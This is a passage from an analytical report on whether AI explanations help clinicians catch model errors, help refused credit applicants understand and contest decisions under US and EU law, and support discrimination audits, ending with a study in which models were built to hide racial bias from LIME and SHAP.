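Other studies used ordinary models that were usually right. The table gives average accuracy, except for the insulin study, which measured how far clinicians' doses were from an expert panel's.

| Task and participants | Design | No AI | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Gain from explanation significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
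| Melanoma (2024), 116 clinicians | Same people, in sequence | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Melanoma (2025), 76 dermatologists | Same people, in sequence | – | 79.9% | 82.7% | Yes |
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | Same people, in sequence | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | No |
| Insulin doses, 8 clinicians | Same people, in sequence | 1.14 units off | 1.01 units off | 0.89 units off | No |
| Radiology cases, 101 radiologists | Separate random groups | Baseline | +5.0 points | +12.2 points | Yes, but not on matched cases |

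In the first melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The model's explanations listed signs that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and outlined where it had found them. These explanations were not purely post-hoc, because the researchers had trained the model to predict the signs and base its diagnosis on them. Seeing the model's diagnosis alone improved clinicians' accuracy by about six percentage points, and adding the explanation improved it by less than one more.

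With explanations, clinicians were 12% more confident in their own diagnoses and trusted the model 18% more than when they saw only its diagnosis. They also agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses more often (67.9% of the time, up from 63%), though this increase was not statistically significant. Clinicians who rarely examined skin this way did best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added.

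The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. It used a more accurate model, showed dermatologists only the model's most confident explanation, and tracked their eye movements. Their accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so this is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device rather than a webcam, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, but the group was small and the increase was not statistically significant.

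However, the dermatologists saw the same 16 images in both phases and always saw the explanations in the second, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But their evidence comes from radiology, and practice at the task could improve performance even if the dermatologists remembered none of the images. A comparison group that saw the images twice without explanations would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of repeating the task.

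Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that used the same order. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Any benefit from practice would have favoured the maps, which came last, so the lack of a significant gain counts against them more strongly than it would in a study with separate groups. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of their 51 imaging studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias. Some of those eight measured impressions more than decisions, such as a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM as understandable and trustworthy.

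*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The explanations came from an extension of SHAP that also scores pairs of features. Adding them to the model's advice reduced the average dose error slightly more than the advice alone did, mostly among clinicians with one to three years of experience.

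In ten further cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with false ones, made by shuffling the contributions assigned to the features. The benefit shrank and in some instances became a loss, and junior clinicians were again the most affected. So clinicians do read and respond to explanations, but they did not reliably recognise the false ones. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so the result doesn't show how much the doses got worse.

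The largest gain comes from a trial of language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with scans in their own words. They randomly assigned the radiologists to get no AI help, a diagnosis from GPT-4 (a much older model than those now in use), a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

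Part of this gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. The radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so those 5 extra points could have raised their accuracy by up to 4.5 points. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format. In these cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and they found no significant effect. They point out that this comparison drops the cases where the format mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured the reasoning. The reasoning may well have helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points.

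The trial also provides evidence on overreliance. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% if they saw the plain answer. If they saw the list of five diagnoses, they followed the wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify errors therefore holds only in comparison with the list. Compared with a plain answer, the reasoning mainly made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists in the trial, so anything that made them follow it more was likely to improve their scores.

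### What the pooled experiments show

Haag's meta-analysis excluded studies that put the same people through several conditions, so it avoids the problem of practice and is largely separate from the evidence above. People given advice with explanations outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but they outperformed people given advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is about one percentage point.

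Even the overall estimate of 0.09 may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Excluding the studies with a high risk of bias reduced the overall estimate to 0.07, just short of significance. Feature attributions had a small significant effect (0.11) and counterfactuals did not (−0.02), but the difference between types of explanation could be due to chance.

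An average effect close to zero can also result from gains in some settings and losses in others. In one experiment that Haag included, participants judged whether a meal's fat content was above a threshold, and seeing example meals helped them detect the AI's mistakes. In another, participants predicted whether a borrower would repay, and feature attributions sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions and do worse than people who saw only the AI's prediction.

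Many of the pooled tasks weren't medical, and the participants were often members of the public. Trained clinicians might use explanations better, although the clinical studies provide little evidence of this. Haag also analysed only overall accuracy, which doesn't measure whether people caught the AI's errors. The meta-analysis is good evidence against assuming that explanations improve decisions, but a particular explanation could still work well for some tasks.

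### Why clinicians miss errors that an explanation could reveal

One likely cause is that readers take a plausible explanation as proof that the advice is right. Chanda and colleagues describe how this could happen with a heat map that highlights the lower left of a mole. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the model used it, so the map seems to confirm what they noticed. But the model may have responded to something medically irrelevant in the same area, such as a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark.

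Their 2024 data partly fit this account. When clinicians and the model agreed, clinicians trusted it slightly more if its stated signs overlapped with the ones they had chosen (correlation 0.087). They did not trust it less when it reported low certainty. Trust scores averaged 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

Developers can make a model's errors harder to catch by correcting its explanations without correcting the model. For example, He and colleagues asked experts to review their explanations, then constrained the explanation method to agree with medical knowledge. For one patient, whose blood sugar had risen after an insulin cut, the original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. The experts considered that wrong, and the constrained version showed it raising the dose.

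The insulin model had not changed, so if it was lowering the dose for that reason, the constraint hid a dangerous fault from clinicians. Experts judged 74.3% of explanation items fully correct, up from 52.5%, but this measures plausibility, and the explanations may have become less faithful to the model as that share rose.

Lack of time is another proposed cause. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, against 63 for its plain answers, and a radiologist with a long list of scans may not read them. In the 2025 melanoma study, dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the screen when they saw explanations, which suggests extra mental work. On the images that the model got wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations, so the explanations do not seem to have prompted a closer look at those images.

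Haste can't be the only reason clinicians miss a model's errors. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit, and the radiologists in their study still accepted about three in ten of the wrong diagnoses that came with wrong reasoning. Time pressure on a real ward would probably increase that share, and fewer clinicians would open the explanation.

A third difficulty is that clinicians often can't check an explanation against the case. A map that highlights bone gives a clinician reason to doubt the model but no evidence about what is wrong with the patient's lungs. A clinician who rejects the advice must then diagnose the patient unaided, and participants in Jabbour's study did so correctly 73% of the time. A written reason such as "fluid at the base of the left lung" is more useful because the radiologist can look for the fluid, whether or not the model relied on it. The example meals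 may have helped for the same reason, since people could compare them with the meal in question.

A checkable explanation saves effort only if checking it is easier than making the diagnosis from scratch, and clinicians may not check it anyway. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step reasoning was wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was also right. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis themselves and ignored the reasoning, which did no harm in those cases. Still, errors in the reasoning do not seem to have determined whether they accepted the advice.

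Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so clinicians stop considering others. If so, longer explanations with more alternatives could increase overreliance, even though listing alternatives is standard medical practice meant to prevent premature conclusions.

### Feedback and the model's record on similar cases

Clinicians might use explanations better if they regularly learned whether the model's advice had been right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. In the typical study, participants completed about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. They therefore had little chance to learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

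Berger and colleagues compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone, a stricter test than Haag's. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48 worse). With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, but the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. In studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

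This pattern would make sense if explanations draw attention to particular features and feedback teaches people when those features are misleading. But only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned participants to receive it or not. Those ten may have differed from the others in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues make a good case for testing feedback in a randomized experiment, but their result does not yet justify relying on explanations in a hospital that provides feedback.

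Feedback is also harder to provide at a hospital than in an experiment. A dermatologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and an emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient they sent home. Clinicians are least likely to get feedback on a missed disease, because a patient everyone considers healthy gets no further tests. Hospitals could instead train staff on old cases with known outcomes, including many that the model got wrong.

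A different approach is to report how reliable the model is for patients like the current one. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the main model would make mistakes. The tree sorts similar cases into groups. The display shows the share of the patient's group that the main model got right, but doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

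They tested it on 272 members of the public, who used personal details to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The main model was right 80% of the time, and participants learned the correct answer after each decision.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Advice alone | 79.0% |
| Advice and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
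| Advice and a confidence score | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Showing the record on similar cases helped no more than showing an ordinary confidence score, which most models already produce, so building the tree brought no clear gain. Both kinds of information may still be more useful than a heat map, since they bear directly on whether to trust a particular piece of advice.

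Showing a model's confidence or its record has the same weakness as showing explanations. Behzad and colleagues chose cases so that the displayed figure was misleadingly high for half of the model's mistakes. Compared with people who saw only the advice, participants who saw either figure were less likely to follow wrong advice when the figure was low, but more likely to follow it when the figure was high. Such errors can affect a whole group of patients, because a model that relies on a shortcut can be wrong about all of them with high confidence.

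*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by some of the same researchers, recommends such records for physicians, apparently based on the same 272-person study. According to its abstract, the records were especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results support a much weaker claim. In those cases, people who saw the record followed the wrong advice slightly, but not significantly, less often than people who saw confidence scores, and more often than people who saw neither.

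Hospitals can also use a model's uncertainty to decide who reads a scan. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Physicians were more accurate than the model on X-rays it was unsure about, while the model was often more accurate where physicians were unsure. Having the model read first and pass uncertain X-rays to physicians gave better results than either alone. Nobody has to interpret an explanation, but this approach gives no protection when the model is confident and wrong, because no physician reads those X-rays.

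### What vignettes can't show about harm to patients

All of these clinical experiments used stored cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Spitzer and colleagues state that they did not assess the harm wrong decisions could cause. Premise 4 therefore remains largely untested, even where an explanation improved accuracy.

Accuracy also does not distinguish missed cancers from false alarms. The 2025 melanoma study averaged the share of melanomas that dermatologists caught and the share of harmless moles that they correctly left alone. A 2.8-point rise in that average could come entirely from a 5.6-point rise in either share. In a clinic that examines 1,000 moles, 20 of them melanomas, that would mean either catching about one more melanoma or sparing about 55 people an unnecessary operation. Both are worthwhile, but only catching more melanomas reduces the risk of death from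 a missed cancer.

Vignettes may exaggerate the danger of overreliance, because in practice a clinician can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. If antibiotics fail to help a patient with supposed pneumonia, someone may reconsider the diagnosis. Vignettes may also understate the danger, because participants know that researchers are watching, and they see wrong advice often. A clinician whose model has been right 200 times in a row has much less reason to study the explanation for the next patient.

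Simulations are closer to clinical practice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They examined a mannequin and the patient's data, and then a researcher playing the nurse asked what fluids and blood-pressure drugs to give over the next hour. Such an experiment can record a dangerous prescription, which is closer to harm than a wrong answer about an X-ray.

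Studies on real wards are rare. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found only six that had evaluated AI tools for this condition in clinical settings, four of them about taking patients off ventilators. Those studies offered little guidance on handling users' errors. Jabbour and colleagues' survey covered the same condition, but with so few ward studies, nobody can say how often the overreliance they found occurs on a ward or how many patients it injures.

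A trial large enough to measure how explanations affect patients would be difficult to run. If explanations reduced serious harm from 2.0% of patients to 1.8%, a trial would need about 75,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital could much more easily count how often clinicians follow advice that later proves wrong, with and without explanations. That would test premise 3 in real use, and doctors could review those cases to estimate how many endangered a patient.

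## Giving reasons to people refused credit

A clinician who doubts a model can examine the patient again, but a person refused a loan has only the lender's letter and their own knowledge of their finances. A lender may refuse someone who would have repaid, because a record is wrong or because the model misjudges people like them. Lenders are badly placed to notice these mistakes because, although they can study the loans that default, they usually never learn whether someone they refused would have repaid. Correcting a mistake therefore depends largely on whether the applicant can spot it and challenge it.

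### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused or how to find out. The statement of reasons is called an adverse action notice. Lenders must also give one to customers whose accounts they close or whose credit limits they refuse to raise. For a new application, the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving all the information it needs.

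The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, publishes an official interpretation of these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under this interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The lender must name a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

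A notice can therefore be accurate and lawful without showing the applicant whether to raise or lower anything. Most people could guess that a longer residence helps, but they could not have guessed that one applicant in Cheon and colleagues' data could gain approval through a change in income only by earning less.

The reasons must also come from the stage of the process that the applicant failed. If a model passes an applicant and a loan officer then refuses them, the notice must give the loan officer's reasons, so a SHAP explanation of the model would be irrelevant. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the notice must name the bankruptcy. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind any credit score they relied on, but the CFPB does not accept those factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons.

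Two CFPB policy statements applied these rules to machine learning, and people still cite them widely. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions. It added in an endnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it is not the real reason.

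Neither circular is in force. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, and raised no specific objection to either circular. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

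One trade article, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, with much the same content as the 2022 circular. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page does not list it, but this is only weak evidence against the report because the page consists mainly of press releases and reports. A new circular would also be surprising given the bureau's stated policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces burdens. It seems safest not to rely on Circular 2026-03 without the bureau's own text.

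The duty to give specific and accurate reasons still applies after the withdrawals because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars impose no legal requirements on companies. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, including the removal of a test for unintentional discrimination, but none concerns the notices sent to people refused credit. Enforcement may have weakened more than the law. The bureau announced in the Federal Register notice that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, although state attorneys general and other regulators can still act.

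### From attributions to principal reasons

A lender that uses SHAP can produce a notice by choosing a group of people to compare the applicant with, combining related features, ranking the results and translating the top few into standard phrases. The lender's choices at each step can change the reasons the applicant receives.

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to make the comparison. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method. In *Innovation spotlight*, an archived blog post, the CFPB dates these examples to 1982 and acknowledges that lenders may be unsure how to apply them to current models.

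They are easy to apply to a scorecard that awards points for each factor and adds them up. If $g_j(x_j)$ is the number of points the applicant gets for factor *j*, and *R* is the comparison group, the applicant's result on that factor relative to the group is

$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}_{R}[g_j(X_j)]$$

This is also the factor's SHAP value when *R* is the reference population. SHAP therefore naturally extends the 1982 methods to models in which factors interact and no factor has its own points. But the lender still has to choose between the two groups.

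In the two-feature loan model, the reference group was all applicants, and the debt ratio counted against the applicant more than income did. Suppose the lender instead compares the same applicant with people who only just reached the pass mark of 0.50. Many of those people have debts almost as high as the applicant's but earn more.

| | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
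| Average score of the group | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Average after fixing only income at the applicant's value | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Average after fixing only debt ratio at the applicant's value | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Applicant's own score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SHAP value of income | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| SHAP value of debt ratio | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| First reason on the notice | Debt ratio | Income |

Both explanations are correct and both methods are acceptable, but they rank the reasons in opposite orders. The first explanation compares the applicant with a typical applicant, and the second compares the applicant with someone who barely got a loan.

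The second comparison seems more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time. If the applicant kept their income but had the debt ratios of people who just passed, their score would average 0.26. If they kept their debt ratio but had those people's incomes, it would average 0.46. Someone who saw "debt ratio" at the top of the notice and paid off debts until their ratio matched that group's would still be far from approval.

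If a model has only two features, the notice would list both whichever comparison group is used. In a model with 20 features, changing the comparison group could remove a feature from the notice. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

Combining related features can also change the order. Suppose a larger model gives income a SHAP value of −0.07 and time in the current job −0.06. It also uses three measures of card debt: the total balance (−0.05), the share of the credit limit in use (−0.04) and the number of cards near their limit (−0.03). If the lender ranks each feature separately, income comes first and none of the card measures makes the top two. If it combines the card measures, they total −0.12 and move to the top. The lender can justify adding them because SHAP values are designed to sum.

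Grouping features also tends to make the ranking more stable when the lender retrains the model, but it loses detail. If one feature in a group has a value of −0.10 and another has +0.08, the group's total is only −0.02. The group may then drop off the notice even though it contains the feature that hurt the applicant most. Under the official interpretation, a lender may not leave out a principal reason.

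A group's name may also be too vague. The CFPB circular cited an example from Regulation B in which a lender considers only references from banks. That lender should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". By the same logic, "credit history" would be a poor name for a group that combines missed payments with recent loan applications, because the applicant could not tell which of the two to deal with.

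To rank the results, the lender discards features that helped the applicant, sorts the rest and keeps the top few. It then looks up a standard phrase for each, called a reason code. This lookup can turn an accurate explanation into a misleading one, especially when the model uses unusual data. Suppose a lender refuses someone because its model counts their profession against them. According to the CFPB circular, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it predicts income. An applicant given that reason might take on extra shifts, which wouldn't change how the model treats their profession. Similarly, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop should probably name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" is too broad.

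A lender could check a finished notice by identifying the features that each phrase describes, replacing the applicant's values for those features with those of people who narrowly passed, and rerunning the model. If the score hardly changes, the notice has probably missed the features that mattered. This tests the whole process, including the grouping and the reason codes, not just the SHAP values.

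### Are reasons accurate if retraining would change them?

Caraker and colleagues' theorem on correlated features implies that a lender's stated reasons may depend partly on the random seed used to train its model. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant in January and give debt ratio as the main reason because its model ranks that first, even though a version retrained in February would rank income first.

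That reason seems accurate in the sense Regulation B requires. The official interpretation refers to the factors "actually" scored, and the February model played no part in the decision. A lender also shouldn't base the notice on an average over 25 retrained models, however stable, because 24 of them never scored the applicant. The lender needs to keep the January model and its comparison group, or nobody can check the reason later.

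An accurate reason may still fail to do what the law intends. According to the CFPB's 2022 circular, the notice is meant to discourage discrimination, let people correct mistakes and help them improve their credit. To correct a mistake, an applicant needs the reason for the decision already made, which is the January reason. But improving their credit takes months, and by then the lender will be using a later model. If they spend half a year paying off debt and the new model gives more weight to income, the notice will have been poor advice even though it was accurate.

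It is unclear how often this happens to borrowers. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of features in the Lending Club data, which suggests that some lenders may rarely have the problem. A lender can test for it by retraining its model several times and checking whether each applicant's main reasons stay the same. If one of those reasons switches between debt ratio and income, the notice can usually list both.

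It is also unclear how much even a stable and accurate notice helps. The 2022 circular cites court opinions and a 1976 Senate report on the benefits of notices, but it gives no figures on how many people corrected an error or later got a loan because of one. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore assumptions in this case.

### What European law requires

EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The law allows exceptions, for instance where the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

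The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that last right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough, but it might be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

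This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It also requires more than the US rules do, since a bare phrase such as "length of residence" would hardly explain how the lender used the person's data. The Court did not set a test for how faithful the explanation must be, although the word "actually" implies that a merely plausible account is not enough.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 13, the developer must make such a system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output. Under Article 14, the developer must also design it so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, avoiding overreliance and overriding it. Of these articles, only Article 86 directly benefits the refused applicant, by giving people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in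 a decision and the decision's main elements. None of the three articles prescribes SHAP or any other method.

The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk systems of this kind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the Act's current text may now give a later date. The Court's ruling does not depend on that date, because it interprets data protection law that already applies.

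### Telling people what to change

Unlike a list of reasons, a counterfactual can give an applicant a target. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that ordinary customers may understand a statement such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower" better than a technical explanation. The lender can verify such a statement by running the model once, so premise 1 is easy to satisfy. The difficulties arise when the applicant tries to act on it.

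Some counterfactuals require impossible changes, such as becoming ten years older. Software can exclude these, but it may then find nothing to recommend. This happened for more than a fifth of the refused applicants in Cheon and colleagues' FICO data. In an honest notice, the lender would tell such applicants that no feasible change was found. This would save them wasted effort and let a regulator ask why the model left so many people with no way to qualify.

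Other counterfactuals fail because changing one thing changes another. Take an invented model that approves anyone with a score of at least 0.50, where

$$\text{score}=0.01\times\text{income in thousands of pounds}+0.03\times\text{years in current job}$$

An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in the same job for five years scores 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. The lender correctly reports that the model would have approved them at £35,000. They find a new job at that salary and apply again, but their years in the job have gone back to zero, so following the advice has lowered their score to 0.35. To be approved, they would need to earn £50,000 in the new job or stay in it for five years at £35,000.

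The counterfactual was true of the model, but it assumed that income could rise while everything else stayed the same. Cheon and colleagues' method can include the other changes that a higher income brings if someone specifies them in advance. Specifying them for everybody is hard, because one applicant may get a pay rise from their current employer and another may have to change jobs. A simpler precaution is to state what the calculation held fixed, for example "£35,000 in your current job".

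Even someone who follows the advice correctly may be refused again because the model has changed. Suppose the same applicant stays put and gets a rise to £35,000 after eight months. Under the old model they would score 0.35 + 0.17 = 0.52 and get the loan. But the lender has since retrained the model, and each £1,000 of income now adds 0.009 to the score instead of 0.01. The applicant scores 0.485, and the lender refuses them again.

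Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a Bank of England warning that complex models may update automatically as new data arrive. They add that banks' existing rules do not make clear what counts as a change to such a model. A lender that does not know when its model has changed can hardly warn applicants that its earlier advice no longer applies.

A lender could promise to honour its advice for a year, but it would then bear the risk that the economy worsens and borrowers with those finances begin to default. US law does not encourage such promises. When a lender offers different terms from those requested, the CFPB does not require it to keep even that offer open for any set period. Without making a promise, a lender could test its advice on several retrained models and recommend a change that succeeds under nearly all of them. This advice would be safer but more demanding, perhaps setting a target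 of £40,000 instead of £35,000, and some people would give up on a loan they could have had.

### Contesting a refusal

Explanations are most useful for contesting a decision when the lender has the wrong data. The mistake is obvious if the letter states the income the lender recorded, as in Wachter and colleagues' example. But a US notice might list only "income", and an applicant whose income the lender understated may conclude that the lender requires a higher one. When the wrong figure comes from a credit report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, so the applicant at least knows where to look. Printing the recorded value beside each reason would expose more mistakes, and lenders could do it without an explanation method.

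Freiesleben and colleagues argue that applicants need more than explanations to contest a decision. An applicant has to find a mistake and show that it affected the outcome. An attribution does not show whether it did, which is one reason they want applicants to be able to rerun the model themselves.

The problem is deeper when the data are right and the applicant thinks the model has misjudged them, as in Freiesleben and colleagues' example of the larger loan that would supposedly have been easier to get. With some invented figures, it is possible to see why that complaint may still fail:

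| Loan requested | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| £11,000 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The explanation has revealed that the model overestimates the chance that the larger loan would be repaid. The lender can admit this fault and still defend the refusal, because the applicant asked for £10,000 and the model's estimate for that amount was exactly right. To overturn the refusal, the applicant would need evidence about their own chance of repaying, such as years of rent paid on time that the model didn't use. Neither an explanation of the model nor unlimited queries to it can supply that evidence.

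Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support a real challenge, because someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation made by a separate system, not the model itself. This is a fair criticism of LIME, whose formula may fit the model badly, but it is less convincing for counterfactuals. If a lender states that its model would approve someone at £45,000, and a rerun at £45,000 produces a refusal, the applicant has shown that the lender's statement about the model itself was false. Freiesleben and colleagues' objection is more serious because it also applies to perfectly accurate explanations.

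An applicant with new evidence needs someone with the power to act on it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point to principles from Singapore's financial regulator, under which people affected by an AI-driven decision should be able to make enquiries, appeal and request a review. Whether a review helps probably depends on what the reviewer sees. A loan officer who sees only the same score and SHAP chart may defer to them, as many clinicians did with wrong diagnoses, while one who also sees the rent records can weigh them against the score.

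### The case for allowing less explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that existing explanation methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They also point out that the rules for managing banks' models demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, because riskier models get more scrutiny and a model that is hard to explain is likely to count as riskier. Buying a model from another company makes it even harder to explain. In a UK survey they cite, half the financial firms only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties.

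They first suggest that developers should have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing the two in a range of scenarios. Their more controversial suggestion is to let firms use some models that fall short of the regulator's standards for explanation, provided that these models perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and firms would need other safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight, and mechanisms that automatically halt the model in extreme conditions. These are the authors' views, not necessarily those of the Bank for International Settlements.

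This is a reasonable way to protect a bank from bad loans, which show up in its accounts, but it would do less for people wrongly refused credit. Suppose a fault in a model makes it refuse 1,000 people, of whom 950 would have repaid, the same rate as among the borrowers it accepts. The default rate does not change, so ordinary monitoring of loan performance would not reveal the fault. If the lender instead approved a random tenth of everyone its model refused, it would lend to about 100 of this group, and about 95 would repay. That could reveal the fault without any explanation of the model, provided that the lender compared repayment across different kinds of applicant. But the lender would also lend to many people who are likely to default, which is expensive for the lender and can harm the borrowers too.

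In the United States, a lender with a waiver from its bank supervisor would still have to send accurate notices, with reasons it could defend for every refusal, because that duty has no exception for models that perform well. Elsewhere, a regulator that grants a waiver could ask for evidence about mistaken refusals as well as defaults before accepting that a model performs better.

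## Auditing for discrimination when the explainer can mislead

A single refusal rarely reveals discrimination, because discrimination is a pattern across many people. Auditors look for that pattern, and their work matters most where a wrong score can deprive someone of their liberty. If a tool such as COMPAS wrongly rates a defendant as at high risk of being arrested again, the defendant may spend months in jail awaiting trial, a harm that can't be reversed.

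Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing. In an adversarial setting their interests conflict, and a company that expects critics to use its explanations against it has little reason to choose revealing ones. Bordt and colleagues add that people trust a human expert's explanations partly because they can test them over a long relationship, in which an expert who gave a false one would lose their trust. A defendant usually gets one explanation and has no way to test it.

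Many organisations will be honest, but an auditor can't know in advance which ones, so the audit has to work even when the organisation has something to hide.

### Harmless explanations of a discriminatory model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested the worst case on ProPublica's data about 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They began with a model that used only race, rating every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. They then built versions that still discriminated against real defendants, but LIME or SHAP usually ranked a meaningless feature first. They did the same with two other datasets. The table shows how often the explanation ranked another feature above the one that decided the case.

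| Data | Feature that decided the case | LIME ranked another feature first | SHAP ranked another feature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
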